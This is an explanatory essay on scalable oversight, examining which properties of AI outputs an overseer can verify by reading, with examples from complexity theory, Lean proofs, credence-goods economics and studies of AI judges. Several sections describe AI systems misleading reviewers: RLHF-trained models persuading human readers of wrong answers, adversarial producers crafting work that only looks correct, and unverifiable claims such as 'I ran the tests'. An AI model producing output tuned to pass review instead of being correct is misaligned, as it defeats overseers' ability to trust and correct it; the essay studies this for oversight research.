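# Which properties of AI outputs can be verified by inspection alone

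## What checking by inspection means

Verifying an AI output means finding out whether it is correct, safe or fit for its purpose. People do this whenever they read a chatbot's answer before acting on it. AI developers do it on a very large scale, because they train their systems on judgements of what the systems write. Verification gets harder as the systems get better. A reader who knows less than the system about the subject, or who has an hour to check something that would take a colleague a week to write, can still catch some faults by reading carefully, but other faults can't be detected from the text alone. Working out which faults a reader can catch is a basic problem for scalable oversight, the search for methods that let a weaker overseer supervise a stronger system, usually with AI help.

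An *output* is whatever the system returns, such as an answer, a proof, a program or a report. A *property* is something that is true or false of an output, such as "the sum is right" or "the advice will work". The *overseer* is the person or weaker AI model that judges the output, with limited time, skill and knowledge. *Inspection* means judging an output only from its text and what the overseer already knows, without running anything, looking anything up, asking questions or waiting to see what happens.

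A check goes beyond inspection if it uses any of four things. The first is *ground truth*, the fact of the matter, which an overseer gets from outside the text through a test, a source or a measurement. The second is interaction, where the overseer questions the system and learns from the replies. The third is time, which some properties need because the facts that would settle them do not exist yet. The fourth is access to the process that made the text, such as a log of the system's actions.

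### A memo about a database

Suppose a company keeps 40 terabytes of order records in its main database, and an AI system writes a memo recommending moving the oldest 30 terabytes to a cheaper archive. The memo contains a cost calculation, a code patch that sends searches for old orders to the archive, citations to two engineering articles, a forecast that the change will save $250,000 over three years, and the sentence "I ran the tests". An engineering manager has half an hour to decide.

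| Part of the memo | Property | What settles it |
|---|---|---|
| Cost calculation | The total follows from the stated figures | Inspection |
| Cost calculation | The stated prices are the vendor's real prices | Ground truth: the price list |
| Code patch | Searches for old orders go to the archive | Inspection, for someone who reads the language |
| Code patch | No order goes missing on the company's own data | Ground truth: a test run |
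| Citations | The articles exist and support the claims beside them | Ground truth: the articles |
| Recommendation | It survives objections that the memo leaves out | Interaction |
| Forecast | The company saves $250,000 over three years | Time |
| "I ran the tests" | The system ran them before writing the sentence | Access to the process |

The manager can check the arithmetic in a minute. At $200 per terabyte, the company now pays $8,000 a month for 40 terabytes. After the move, it would pay $2,000 for the 10 terabytes that stay and $600 for the 30 in the archive, at $20 per terabyte, so it would save $5,400 a month. The page contains all the figures needed for this check, but it doesn't show whether $20 is the real price.

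Asking the AI questions can reveal what its text omits. If the manager asks how long it takes to retrieve an archived order for an auditor, and the AI replies that it takes twelve hours, the manager has reason to reconsider the recommendation. The reply is a new output that also needs checking.

The claim "I ran the tests" is easy to mistake for a claim about the patch. If the manager runs the tests herself and they pass, she learns that the patch passes them, but not whether the system ran them. That matters if she plans to rely on the system's reports in the future.

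A reader also has to judge whether a test checks the right thing. *Trust, but verify, audit and attribute* (2026), a framework for checking AI-produced research, separates the claim that an author states, the artefact that a computer runs (a formal theorem, a statistical script, a simulation) and the verdict that the tool reports. A validated tool reliably produces the right verdict on an artefact, but no tool checks that the artefact matches the claim, so a proof assistant (a program that checks formal proofs) can correctly accept a proof of the wrong theorem. Similarly, the memo's tests might cover orders from only one country, and the manager would have to find that out by reading the tests, which is itself inspection.

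### Why whole tasks are the wrong unit

The memo, like most documents that people use at work, doesn't fit naturally into either category when entire tasks are classified as easy or hard to verify. People commonly call code and mathematics easy to verify, and essays and business strategy hard.

In *One note in three*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) audited clinical notes that three commercial AI products wrote from 142 medical consultations. A panel of AI reviewers with access to the full transcripts tried to refute each suspected error. The panel confirmed 32.2% of the suspected wrong doses or measurements, but only 4.5% of the suspected cases where a note presented a plan or possibility as done or definite. The reviewers could compare a dose directly with the transcript, but they had to judge how firm a statement the clinician's words justified. This sevenfold difference appeared within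 a single kind of document, though Fox and colleagues acknowledge that some of it may come from an earlier filter that decided which suspected errors reached the panel.

In code and mathematics, too, programs can check some properties but not others. *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* (Spangher, Huang et al., 2026) uses 317 million human judgements on 2.8 million texts, including decisions to merge a code change or to accept an answer on a mathematics forum. It compares how well three kinds of model predict those judgements: one that uses only executable programs, one that adds written criteria applied by a language model, and one that also learns from the texts. The part that neither programs nor written criteria captured ranged from 8% to 28% across software tasks and from 8% to 26% across mathematics tasks. The judgements record what people accepted or liked,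 so these figures don't measure how many bugs tests miss. They do suggest that a program can establish that a patch passes its tests without establishing that the maintainers want it.

A single verdict on a task can also hide gradual change. *Three years of progress in 500 lines of code* follows 12 models, spanning three years, on one research-reproduction task. A seemingly sudden new ability turned out to be a steady trend once the measurement was fine-grained enough.

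### Who is checking, and for how long

Which properties a reader can check by inspection depends on what the reader knows, so the table above would look different for another reader. A database engineer might see at a glance that the patch mishandles orders still under dispute, while a finance director might read the same lines and see nothing wrong. *CAPE* (2025), which proposes checking model outputs against explicit policies, cites work by Su and colleagues on yes-or-no judgements of answers in medicine, chemistry and economics. Different AI models largely agreed on these judgements when they had an expert's reference answer to compare with. Agreement doesn't guarantee that the judgements were correct, and an expert had to write the reference answer first, but the later checks needed much less expertise.

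The time available for checking matters as much. *More Claims, Less Evidence* (2026) is about long AI-generated documents that readers use as a whole, even though reviewers can check only a few of the claims. Suppose exactly one of a report's *n* claims is false, and a reviewer checks *m* claims at random without making mistakes. The reviewer misses the false claim with probability 1 − *m*/*n*. With 10 claims and 3 checks, that is 70%. If the system pads the report with 40 more true claims, it rises to 94%. A pass is then weaker evidence that the report is free of false claims, because a flawed report passes almost as often as a clean one. Each claim is as easy to check as before, but the reviewer has less chance of establishing the property "this report contains no false claim" in the time available.

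### Possible, easy, and easier than producing

People often conflate three claims about verification: that someone can check a property at all, that checking it is easy, and that checking it is easier than producing the output.

*Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* (Wei, 2025) compares the effort of checking a solution with the effort of producing it. A sudoku takes a while to solve and moments to check. Adding two 900-digit numbers takes about as much work to check as to do, so a check can be routine without being easier than production. Anyone can propose a novel diet in a sentence, but a trial of its benefits would take years. A check can also be hard and still be far easier than production. For example, a specialist may need months to go through a proof that took others decades to find.

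Wei also gives the example of a large website, which takes engineers years to build but which any layperson can check quickly. That seems right for checking whether the pages load and the buttons work, but a layperson can't tell by clicking around whether the site keeps its users' passwords safe.

For an overseer with a deadline, the comparison with production may not be the one that counts. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) treats verification as measurement after the fact and counts a task *i* as verifiable when

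c_H(*i*) < *B*,

where c_H(*i*) is what it costs a human expert to measure the true quality of the output within an acceptable delay, and *B* is the most that anyone will pay for the check. The cost of production does not appear in the inequality. A check can be a thousand times cheaper than the work and still exceed the budget. Producers can sometimes bring the cost down by supplying a *witness*, extra text such as a proof or a pointed-out bug that makes a property easy to confirm, and complexity theory has an exact account of when short witnesses exist.

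*Benchmarking real work* calls a task fuzzy to the degree that it is hard to evaluate, either because the goal is unclear or because success is hard to check even when the goal is known. The claim "The archive is the best option" is fuzzy because its goal is unclear, since "best" could mean cheapest, fastest, or best for the staff who maintain the system. Until the manager writes a *specification*, an exact statement of the requirements the output must meet, she has nothing definite to check, and more time or better tools will not help her much.

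### Sound checks and complete checks

An overseer can accept something false or reject something true. A check is *sound* if false claims rarely pass it and *complete* if true claims usually do. The *miss rate*, the share of flawed outputs that an overseer accepts, measures how far a check falls short of soundness. Soundness alone is easy to achieve, since an overseer who rejects every output never accepts a flawed one.

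The clinical audit has evidence on both soundness and completeness. The panel judged claims of the form "this note contains this error". A physician, one of the audit's authors, reviewed 21 confirmed errors without knowing the panel's verdicts and upheld 20. An independent clinician reviewed 12 others and upheld them all. By that measure the check was sound. Mixed in with these were 13 suspected errors that the panel had rated important but then rejected, and the two clinicians judged all 13 genuine. This suggests that the check was not complete, although 13 is a small sample from a pool of 1,697.

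Most of this was due to how strict the instructions were. When Fox and colleagues told a model to refute any suspicion that it defensibly could, it confirmed 9.3% of 1,295 candidates. When they gave the same model the same evidence but told it to apply the standard of an informal read before sign-off, it confirmed 79.0%, and neither figure is the true error rate.

How the two terms apply depends on which claim the overseer is testing. The strict panel is sound on the claim "this note contains an error". But its strictness is a weakness for a hospital that wants to know whether a note is free of errors, because each real error the panel doesn't count leaves the note looking cleaner than it is.

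### What training can reward

Developers use checks to build AI systems as well as to approve their work. In reinforcement learning, a model produces outputs, an evaluator scores them, and training makes high-scoring kinds of output more likely. The evaluator may be a person, another model or a program such as a test suite. The score can reflect only what the evaluator can detect. If the evaluator cannot distinguish a forecast that will come true from one that only sounds well founded, both get the same score, and training has no direct way to reinforce the true one. It will reinforce whatever the evaluator did respond to, perhaps a confident tone.

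Wei turns this into a rule that the ease of training AI on a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is. This seems right as a rough guide to where progress comes fastest, though Wei doesn't measure anything precisely enough to support "proportional". Spangher and colleagues found a related trade-off in their preference models, which lost more of the preference that people can't put into words as they emphasised the criteria that people can. A model may still acquire a property that nobody checked, by generalizing from cases where people could check it. Training can also make a check less reliable, because it selects for outputs that pass.

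### Search, experience and credence goods

Economists drew up a similar classification in the 1970s, with a buyer in place of the overseer. Phillip Nelson (1970) distinguished search goods, which a buyer can judge by looking before the purchase, from experience goods, whose quality shows only in use. *The Economics of Credence Goods* (Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter, 2011) gives clothes as an example of the first and wine as an example of the second. *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud* (Darby and Karni, 1973) added credence goods, which have qualities that, "although worthwhile, cannot be evaluated in normal use" (quoted in Rehsmann, Roussillon and Schweinzer, 2023, *Contesting Fake News*). Darby and Karni's example was the removal of an appendix, whose value depends on whether the organ was diseased.

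The memo's arithmetic resembles a search good, and its forecast resembles an experience good. The claim "I ran the tests" is close to a case that Dulleck and colleagues describe, in which a mechanic charges for a filter change he never made. They also mention goods that differ only in how they were produced, such as tuna from dolphin-friendly fishing, which looks and tastes the same as other tuna.

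Chiu and Karni (2020) note in *Competitive Equilibrium Fraud in Markets for Credence-Goods* that after a repair, the customer can typically judge whether the service was sufficient to fix the problem, but not whether it was necessary. Similarly, a year after the move to the archive, the manager will know that the storage bill fell, but not whether she could have cut it for free by deleting duplicate records.

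Economists also had to decide whether to classify whole goods or their attributes. *The Economics of Consumer Information Acquisition* (1980), a survey article, recommends applying "search" and "experience" to attributes, which is the same step as going from tasks to properties. The category also depends on the buyer. Dulleck and Kerschbamer (2006), in *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists*, point out that a customer who can make the diagnosis may have no credence problem at all. They cite a Swiss study in which the average person was a third more likely to have one of seven major operations than physicians and their families were. For other customers, they repeat the folk advice to ask the mechanic to leave the replaced part in the trunk. The old part is evidence that a replacement took place, and a customer who can recognise a defect may also learn whether the car needed it.

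*AI as a Credence Good* (2026) applies the scheme to AI services, where buyers can usually observe price and speed, but reliability and the consequences of errors often remain partly hidden even after use. The comparison is limited because the seller in the standard models knows what the customer needs and may profit from hiding it, whereas an AI system that gets the archive price wrong may lack the correct information. The false sentence looks the same whether the cause is deceit or missing information.

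Liability, the economists' best remedy, does not transfer easily to AI either. In an experiment with 936 participants, Dulleck and colleagues found that liability had a crucial effect on market efficiency, while letting buyers verify which service they had received had at best a minor one. But the experiment imposed liability through rules that prevented sellers from supplying insufficient quality. An AI developer cannot prevent insufficient work just by making a rule, because someone first has to recognise it. An overseer who mistakenly rewards a bad memo during training also makes the next bad memo more likely, whereas a customer fooled by a mechanic loses the price of a repair.

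## Properties that can be settled on the page

The engineering manager could check the memo's arithmetic in a minute because three conditions held. She had a specification that the saving must equal the present cost minus the future cost. The proof was short, only a few lines of working. Every premise was either on the page, like the volumes and prices, or something she already knew, like how to multiply. An overseer can settle a property by reading when all three conditions hold, but if one fails, reading more carefully doesn't help.

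The vendor's real prices fail the condition about premises because they aren't in the memo. Other properties lack a specification. Suppose a shopper asks an AI which fridge is best for her, judged by her own long-term values. She can't write down a test for the best fridge, because her stated preferences and past purchases are unreliable guides to those values. Even a mathematical proof that one model is best would not help her much, because she doesn't understand her values well enough to notice if the proof assumed something wrong about them. She can, however, easily check that the fridge fits the gap in her kitchen.

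A property can have an exact specification but no short witness, meaning a short text that would let a reader confirm it. One example is the number of ways to set a thousand switches so that they satisfy every rule on a list. A correct count is easy to define, but complexity theorists, who study how much work computational problems take, generally believe that for many such lists the count has no short witness.

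### Short witnesses

Complexity theory has an exact definition of properties with short witnesses. A property belongs to the class NP if there is a checking procedure *V* and a polynomial *p* such that

*x* has the property if and only if some *w* with |*w*| ≤ *p*(|*x*|) makes *V*(*x*, *w*) accept.

Here *x* is the text that the overseer is judging, *w* is the witness, and the bars stand for length. The polynomial *p*, such as *n*² or *n*³, limits how long the witness can be for a text of a given length. A polynomial in the text's length also limits the number of steps *V* can take. The definition makes the check sound, because no witness gets *V* to accept an *x* that lacks the property. It also makes the check complete in the sense that every *x* with the property has a witness that *V* accepts, though someone still has to find it.

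Cook (2024), in *Asymmetric generation / verification costs*, gives the example of multiplying two 1,000-digit primes and asking someone to recover them from the product. Finding the primes is practically impossible, but checking a proposed pair takes a split second. The example also shows that verification can depend heavily on what the AI includes in its output. An AI can easily produce a number that is the product of exactly two primes by multiplying two primes, but a reader who receives only the product has no practical way to confirm that it has this property. If the AI also provides the primes, the reader can confirm it at once.

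Under the definition, even a very long witness can count as short. A ten-page memo has about 30,000 characters, so a witness of *n*³ characters for it would run to 27 trillion. For a manager with half an hour, a witness is short only if she can get through it in that time.

### One flaw, or none

A single order and the lines of code that drop it are a short witness for the claim "this patch loses some orders". The claim "this patch loses no orders" covers every order the company might ever store, so a thousand correctly handled orders don't prove it. Properties like this, whose violations have short witnesses, form the class co-NP. Complexity theorists widely believe that some of these properties have no short witness when they hold.

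The Jacobian conjecture says that every polynomial map satisfying a certain condition has a polynomial inverse. Mathematicians had tried for decades to prove it when, in July 2026, an AI model helped to find a counterexample in three dimensions. Chuma, Otsuka and colleagues (2026) note in *Where Polanyi Meets Galois* that a reader can verify the counterexample with a brief calculation. No comparably simple calculation could have proved the conjecture, since it covers infinitely many maps.

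Some "for all" claims have short proofs that a reader can check. A prime number has no smaller divisor except 1. That is a claim about a very long list of possible divisors, yet mathematicians know how to write short certificates that a number is prime. Similarly, if a patch copies each order to the archive, confirms the copy and only then deletes the original, a short argument shows that no order is lost, provided that the database's copy and delete commands work as documented. Another patch might be just as safe but so tangled that nobody can find such an argument. The producer therefore has some control over whether the overseer can check the work.

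Confirming one flaw is easier than confirming that there are none, which also limits what a fault-finding assistant can do. Suppose an AI reports a bug, the manager fixes it, and they repeat this until the AI finds no more. Each report is easy to confirm and each fix may improve the patch, but some bugs may remain when the process stops.

### The argument about halting programs

Checking whether an output has a property can be harder than producing an output that has it. John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, gives the example of programs that halt, meaning that they eventually stop instead of running forever. Writing one is trivial, since a program that prints "hello" and stops will do, but Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can correctly decide, for every program, whether it halts. Wentworth argues that the common intuition that verification is easier than generation comes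 from problems in NP, where easy verification is part of the definition.

The same difficulty affects almost any question about what software does. Rice's theorem shows that no general procedure can decide whether a program's behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have the property or none do. *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'*, from Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), describes how this extends to safety. For any harmless program, we can write a second one that runs the first and then calls an unsafe function. The second program reaches the unsafe function only if the first one halts. A procedure that could always detect unsafe behaviour would therefore solve the halting problem, which Turing showed is impossible.

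Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, replies that an overseer doesn't have to judge every possible program. If she asks for a pile of sand more than six inches tall and gets one of 6.000001 inches, she can ask for a taller pile. If she asks for a program that halts and gets one that searches for a contradiction in the axioms of arithmetic, she can ask for another. She gives up completeness to keep soundness. In a simple programming language, for example, she could accept only programs without loops or recursive calls. She would reject many programs that halt, but she would never accept one that runs forever.

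Christiano also points out that it is extremely hard to tell whether code has a security problem but quite easy to confirm a correct report of one. AI systems could write such reports.

Wentworth replies that an overseer's check has to work on whatever she receives, and an adversary will search for a program that looks obviously fine but isn't, so she will have no reason to send it back. He thinks reviewing a paper seems easier than writing one only because reviewers don't have to catch everything. If the penalty for missing an error were death, almost nobody would feel competent to review. Christiano answers that nobody would be competent to write papers either if the penalty for including an error were the same.

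Much of the remaining disagreement is over whether some flaws are unrecognisable to an overseer even after someone points them out. Christiano asks for an example in software. He looked at results from the Underhanded C Contest, whose entrants hide malicious behaviour in innocent-looking code, and found that laypeople could recognise the tricks fairly quickly once someone had pointed them out. Wentworth says that people would mostly fail to notice unrecognisable flaws even if they were common, so the lack of known examples is weak evidence against them. He adds that juries are unreliable even though lawyers point out the problems in each other's cases. Christiano responds that researchers can look for flaws that take one, ten or a hundred hours to confirm, and that someone who reports a security hole can prove it by carrying out the attack. Carrying out the attack is a test, so it goes beyond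 inspection.

The halting problem alone is weak evidence that overseers will fail, because it rules out a procedure that works for all programs, and an overseer has only one to check. Wentworth's point about adversaries is more serious, though how serious depends on the overseer's rule for accepting work. The rule "contains no loops" is as reliable with a hostile producer as with an honest one, but "looks obviously right to me" is not, because a producer can search for work that gives this impression, and training can select for it. Christiano's remedy also needs some version of the work to be obviously right. The manager can send back the memo's three-year forecast as often as she likes, but she won't be able to confirm any version by reading it. Much of the wider dispute about delegating research to AI is about how many important properties, like the accuracy of the forecast, can't be confirmed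 by reading.

### Checking a matrix product without redoing it

An overseer can sometimes check a long calculation quickly by choosing her checks at random. Suppose an AI multiplies two matrices, *A* and *B*, which are tables of numbers with *n* rows and *n* columns, and returns a matrix *C* as the product. Each of the product's *n*² entries takes *n* multiplications to work out, so redoing the whole calculation by the textbook method takes *n*³ multiplications, or a billion when *n* = 1,000.

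In 1977 the computer scientist Rusins Freivalds published a much faster check. The overseer picks a random column *r* of *n* zeros and ones and compares *A*(*Br*) with *Cr*. She multiplies *B* by *r* first and then *A* by the result, so she never works out *AB*. Multiplying a matrix by a column takes *n*² multiplications. One round needs three of these products, or 3 million multiplications for *n* = 1,000. If *C* is correct, *A*(*Br*) and *Cr* are always equal.

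If *C* is wrong, they disagree at least half the time. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, apply the check to a matrix product from a language model and give the proof. Let *D* = *AB* − *C* be the matrix of errors, and suppose that the entry *D_jk*, in row *j* and column *k*, is not zero. The two sides differ in row *j* by

*D_j1* *r_1* + *D_j2* *r_2* + … + *D_jn* *r_n*.

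If every other number in *r* is fixed, changing *r_k* from 0 to 1 changes this sum by *D_jk*, which is not zero. The sum can therefore be zero for at most one of the two values, and each value has probability 1/2. So a wrong product passes one round with probability at most 1/2, wherever the error is. With a fresh *r* each time, it passes 20 rounds with probability at most (1/2)²⁰, or about one in a million. The 20 rounds take roughly 60 million multiplications instead of a billion, including the trivial ones by 0 and 1.

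Recomputing a random sample of entries would work much less well. With 60 million multiplications, the overseer could recompute 60,000 of the million entries in *C*. If one entry were wrong, she would miss it 94% of the time. Freivalds' check does better because even a single wrong entry changes the comparison for half of all possible columns *r*.

Most documents aren't structured to spread errors out like this. Zhang and colleagues consider a conference schedule with ten sessions and 100 requirements, such as that no speaker is in two rooms at once. A bad schedule may break only one requirement, so a random check may have only a 1% chance of finding the problem. A reviewer who does nine checks in ten correctly needs 332 random checks, all passed, to guarantee that her risk of accepting a bad schedule is at most 5%. She would do better to check each of the 100 requirements once, carefully.

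Freivalds' check also requires the AI to commit to *C* before the overseer picks *r*. If the AI had *r* in advance, it could put its errors in the columns of *C* that *r* multiplies by zero, and the check would miss them. Interactive proofs, in which a weak verifier questions a powerful prover, often rely on unpredictable questions for the same reason.

### What a reader can settle in ordinary documents

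Rules about format usually meet all three conditions. A reader can confirm that a summary has fewer than 200 words or that every row of a table has a date. Arithmetic meets them too, if the document shows its figures and working.

Constraints may take longer to check, because "no two sessions clash" is a claim about every pair of sessions. But a reader can check every case when the list is short, and ten sessions make only 45 pairs. The stated constraints may still leave out something people want. For example, a schedule without clashes can put the main speaker on at seven in the morning.

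Internal consistency is also visible on the page. If the memo lists 30 terabytes of data to move in its introduction and 25 in its cost table, the manager knows that something is wrong, even if she knows nothing about databases. She can't tell from the contradiction alone which figure to correct.

An overseer can check by inspection whether a document is faithful to a source once she has the source in front of her. The manager had to look up the memo's two engineering articles. If the AI had included the passages it relied on, she could have compared them with its claims, though she would still have had to trust that the quotations were genuine. Even with the full source, some comparisons are harder than others, as with the doses and plans in the audit of clinical notes.

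Omissions are harder to rule out than to point out. One missing allergy shows that a medical summary is incomplete, but to confirm that it leaves out nothing important, a reader has to read the entire source and know what counts as important.

### What a proof checker settles

A formal proof lets an overseer confirm a claim about infinitely many cases. In Lean, a language for writing mathematics that a computer can check, every step of a proof must follow fixed rules. Running the checker is more than reading, but it brings in no outside facts, and a sufficiently patient person could do the same work by hand. The AI that looks for the proof doesn't have to be reliable because, as *Trust, but verify, audit and attribute* notes, its mistakes can make the check fail but cannot make a false statement pass.

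Checking a proof in Lean greatly reduces how much a person has to read. In September 2026 OpenAI published a proof, with a Lean version, that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, can blow up in finite time. To find out whether the theorem is true, a reader can check the formal statement and the definitions it uses, and let Lean check the proof. Two months later, AI systems from Anthropic and OpenAI proved VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic counterpart of P ≠ NP, again with Lean versions. A reader of those proofs has to confirm that the formal definitions of VP and VNP are the standard ones, because Lean would also accept a valid proof about two other classes.

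Lean checks the formal proof, not the prose proof that accompanies it. *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) compares parts of OpenAI's paper with its Lean code. One lemma in the paper controls *m* derivatives of a function by using *m* + 4 derivatives of another. The closest result in Lean is weaker because it uses *m* + 5, and its proof uses a different infinite sum. The paper and the code also give different bounds and arguments for an estimate about pressure. Bastounis and colleagues don't claim that the prose is wrong, and they accept that the theorem is correct. But a mathematician who wants to reuse the paper's lemma can't rely on Lean to have verified it.

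When an AI translates a prose proof into Lean, the reasoning can change because the AI succeeds as soon as Lean accepts the result. Bastounis and colleagues gave ChatGPT a faulty proof that *x*³ − *x*² − *x* + 1 is never negative when *x* is at least −1. The proof factored the expression as (*x* − 1)(*x* + 1)². A reader can find the mistake by trying *x* = 0, which makes the original expression 1 and the factored one −1. ChatGPT worked out the correct factors, (*x* − 1)²(*x* + 1), and returned a valid Lean proof. The theorem is true, but someone who saw only that Lean had accepted the "translation" might conclude that the faulty proof was right.

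A mismatch in the statement is worse, since the proof may then be about something else. Bastounis and colleagues give the example of an AI that is meant to formalise "there are infinitely many odd numbers" but writes "prime" instead of "odd". Both statements are true and provable, so Lean can accept a proof of the wrong one. Errors in definitions can be harder to see. A textbook might define a number as the smallest *n* for which a certain equation has no solution. If the equation has a solution for every *n*, the number doesn't exist. But Lean's standard function for the smallest element of a set of natural numbers returns 0 when the set is empty, so Lean can still accept later statements about the nonexistent number.

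Bastounis and colleagues prove that no program can always tell whether such a definition makes sense, even if it can solve the halting problem. Like Turing's result, this is about all possible texts, and many single statements are easy to compare. The practical difficulty is the amount of text. In spring 2026 Meta announced that AI had translated 26 mathematics textbooks into about 500,000 lines of Lean code. Other AI systems had done most of the checking for faithfulness. Jack McCarthy, one of the Lean users who examined the code, looked at a book for which Meta reported that 56% of the target statements were done, and he couldn't find a single statement without a fatal error.

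How much a reader must compare depends on what they want to know. *Trust, but verify, audit and attribute* distinguishes a formal version that matches the author's statement from one that also follows the author's argument. A reader who only wants to know whether a theorem is true needs the statements to match, which may mean comparing a page or two. An author who wants to know whether her own proof works needs the arguments to match as well. One test in the framework is to remove or change one assumption at a time and run the check again. If the proof still passes without an assumption that should matter, the formal statement is probably wrong. Agreement between several AI systems is no evidence that the statement is faithful, because they may all misread the claim in the same way.

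Many AI-written proofs have no formal version, so readers have to check the prose. OpenAI released 719 mathematics manuscripts in October 2026, and about 42% of their main results had been formalised in Lean.

### Why consistency is not truth

When an overseer can't check any answer directly, she can still check whether several answers fit together. Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, describe a general form for such checks. If questions *x_1*, …, *x_n* stand in some relation *P*, then their true answers must stand in some relation *Q*. A model *f* is consistent on these questions if

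*P*(*x_1*, …, *x_n*) implies *Q*(*f*(*x_1*), …, *f*(*x_n*)).

For example, a team can't win the football World Cup without surviving the group stage, so a model that gives Argentina a 50% chance of winning must give it at least a 50% chance of surviving the group stage. If it doesn't, the overseer knows years before the tournament that at least one of the two forecasts is wrong, though not which one. Fluri and colleagues collected answers by asking the models related questions, but a reader can apply the same rule to forecasts within a single report.

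These checks exposed errors even in a system that plays chess far better than any person. Leela Chess Zero scores a position from −1 for a certain loss to 1 for a certain win. If a position has no pawns and castling is no longer possible, rotating or mirroring the board doesn't change the game, so the score should stay the same. In 0.6% of 200,000 such positions, it changed by more than 0.25. In one position from a master-level game, Leela gave Black a 68% chance of winning, then 0% after Black played the move Leela recommended. An amateur who couldn't judge the position could still see that these two numbers are inconsistent.

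Passing the checks establishes much less. A forecaster that answered 50% to every question about whether something will happen would be useless, but it would pass three of the four kinds of check that Fluri and colleagues used on language models. Its probabilities for an event and its opposite would add up to one. Its answer would stay the same however someone phrased the question. It would also satisfy Bayes' rule, which links the probability of *A* given *B* to that of *B* given *A*, because both sides of the equation would come to 25%.

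Making a model pass one check may not help it pass the others. When Fluri and colleagues told GPT-4 to consider each question together with its opposite, serious conflicts between its answers to the two fell from 10.9% to 2.9% of cases, but serious conflicts between its answers to paraphrases of the same question rose from 12.5% to 17.3%.

Consistency can still be useful evidence about which forecaster to trust. Paleka and Sudhir (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, measure inconsistency by how much a trader could earn from it. Suppose a model gives each of two parties a 60% chance of winning the same election. By its forecasts, a ticket that pays $1 if the first party wins is worth 60 cents, and so is the same ticket for the second party. A trader who sells both tickets at those prices collects $1.20 and pays out at most $1, since only one party can win. Paleka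 and Sudhir found that models with better consistency scores also tended to have better Brier scores, which measure how far forecast probabilities were from what happened. That correlation comes from comparing forecasters across many questions, so it can't show that any particular forecast is right. It might also weaken if developers trained models to be consistent, since a model can become consistent without learning anything about the future.

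## How often readers miss visible flaws, and what training does to the rate

Two forecasts that each give a different party a 60% chance of winning the same election are visibly inconsistent, but a reader with half an hour may never compare them if they are thirty pages apart in a report. How often readers miss such flaws also depends on how developers trained the model, because training on readers' approval rewards outputs whose flaws readers overlook.

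### Flaws in plain sight

*Can AI Agents Deliver Verifiable Network-Wide Outcomes Across Authority Boundaries?* (Zhang, Huang and Qiu, 2026) describes a system in which AI agents change the settings of a computer network's routers. The system then queries the routers for their current state and records the results in a dossier, which a language model reads to judge whether the change worked. To test the model, the researchers made four altered copies of each of six sound dossiers. Every altered copy had one visible defect: an outdated snapshot, output from an unlisted command, an observation that a later one contradicted, or a monitoring summary presented as a router's raw output.

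Two models, GPT-5.4 mini and GPT-5.3 Codex Spark, read each of the 30 dossiers three times, in random order and without labels. Both accepted every dossier on every reading, including the 24 altered ones. A simple rule-based program rejected those 24 and accepted the six sound dossiers.

The program had an advantage because Zhang, Huang and Qiu wrote it for these four defects, and it can't recognise any others. The sample is also small. If the 24 dossiers were independent, a model that catches only 12% of such defects would have a 95% chance of catching at least one, but the dossiers came from only six network tasks. Neither model was a flagship. Even so, both missed all of the defects, which a few fixed rules could find.

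A second opinion didn't help because the two models missed the same 24 flaws, so their agreement was no evidence that the dossiers were sound. If two reviewers each miss 10% of flaws, only 1% get past both when their misses are independent, but 10% do when they miss the same ones.

People miss visible flaws too. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) hired 35 people experienced in careful reading, many of them teachers, writers or editors. Each saw a passage, a question with two possible answers, and a model's argument for one of them. When the model was wrong, they accepted its answer 41.0% of the time on one set of questions and 46.7% on another, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. The passages contained the information they needed to judge the answer, but averaged about 5,000 tokens, or about 15 minutes of reading, and they had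 three minutes.

Any false step in a mathematical proof is on the page, and one is enough to make the proof invalid, but it can still be hard to find. In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) list compelling but false proofs among the errors of current frontier models, citing Feldman and Karbasi (2025).

### What gets through a review

A miss rate doesn't tell an overseer how much of the work she has accepted is flawed. That also depends on how much of the work was correct to begin with. Let *c* be the share of outputs that are correct and *m* the miss rate, and suppose that correct outputs always pass. The flawed share of all outputs is 1 − *c*, and a fraction *m* of those get through, so the accepted outputs consist of a correct share *c* and a flawed share (1 − *c*)*m*. The share of accepted outputs that are flawed is therefore

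*f* = (1 − *c*)*m* / ((1 − *c*)*m* + *c*).

For 1,000 outputs, this gives:

| Share correct, *c* | Miss rate, *m* | Correct and accepted | Flawed but accepted | Flawed share of accepted, *f* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 900 | 10 | 1% |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 100 | 90 | 47% |
| 0.1 | 0.5 | 100 | 450 | 82% |

The reader catches nine flaws in ten in both of the first two rows. That is enough when the model is usually right, but almost half of the outputs she approves are flawed when the model is usually wrong.

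The formula is simpler in terms of odds. Before the review, the odds that an output is flawed are (1 − *c*)/*c*, and passing the review multiplies them by *m*. A reader with a miss rate of 10% cuts the odds tenfold, whatever they were. She can cut them further with help, such as from AI critics that point out bugs.

The assumption that correct outputs always pass is generous. If the reader in the second row also rejected half the correct outputs, she would accept 50 good ones and 90 bad ones, and *f* would rise to 64%. In practice, *m* also tends to be higher where *c* is lower, because a task hard enough to make the model fail often is likely to be hard for the reader too.

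### When a second model can check the first

Models are cheaper than human readers, so developers want to use one model to check another. *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* (Gorbett and Jana, 2026) compares several ways of doing this with small models of up to 8 billion parameters. The simplest is to ask the second model whether the first model's answer is right.

Another way is to measure how surprising the second model finds the answer. A language model assigns a probability to every token (a word or part of a word) that might come next. If the answer has *T* tokens and the second model gives them probabilities *p_1*, …, *p_T*, its surprise is

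exp(−(log *p_1* + … + log *p_T*)/*T*).

For a one-token answer, the score is 1/*p*, where *p* is the probability the second model assigns to that token. A probability of 50% gives a score of 2, and 1% gives a score of 100. If one model confidently answers that the United States entered the Second World War in 1942, a second model that assigns most of its probability to 1941 will give that answer a high score.

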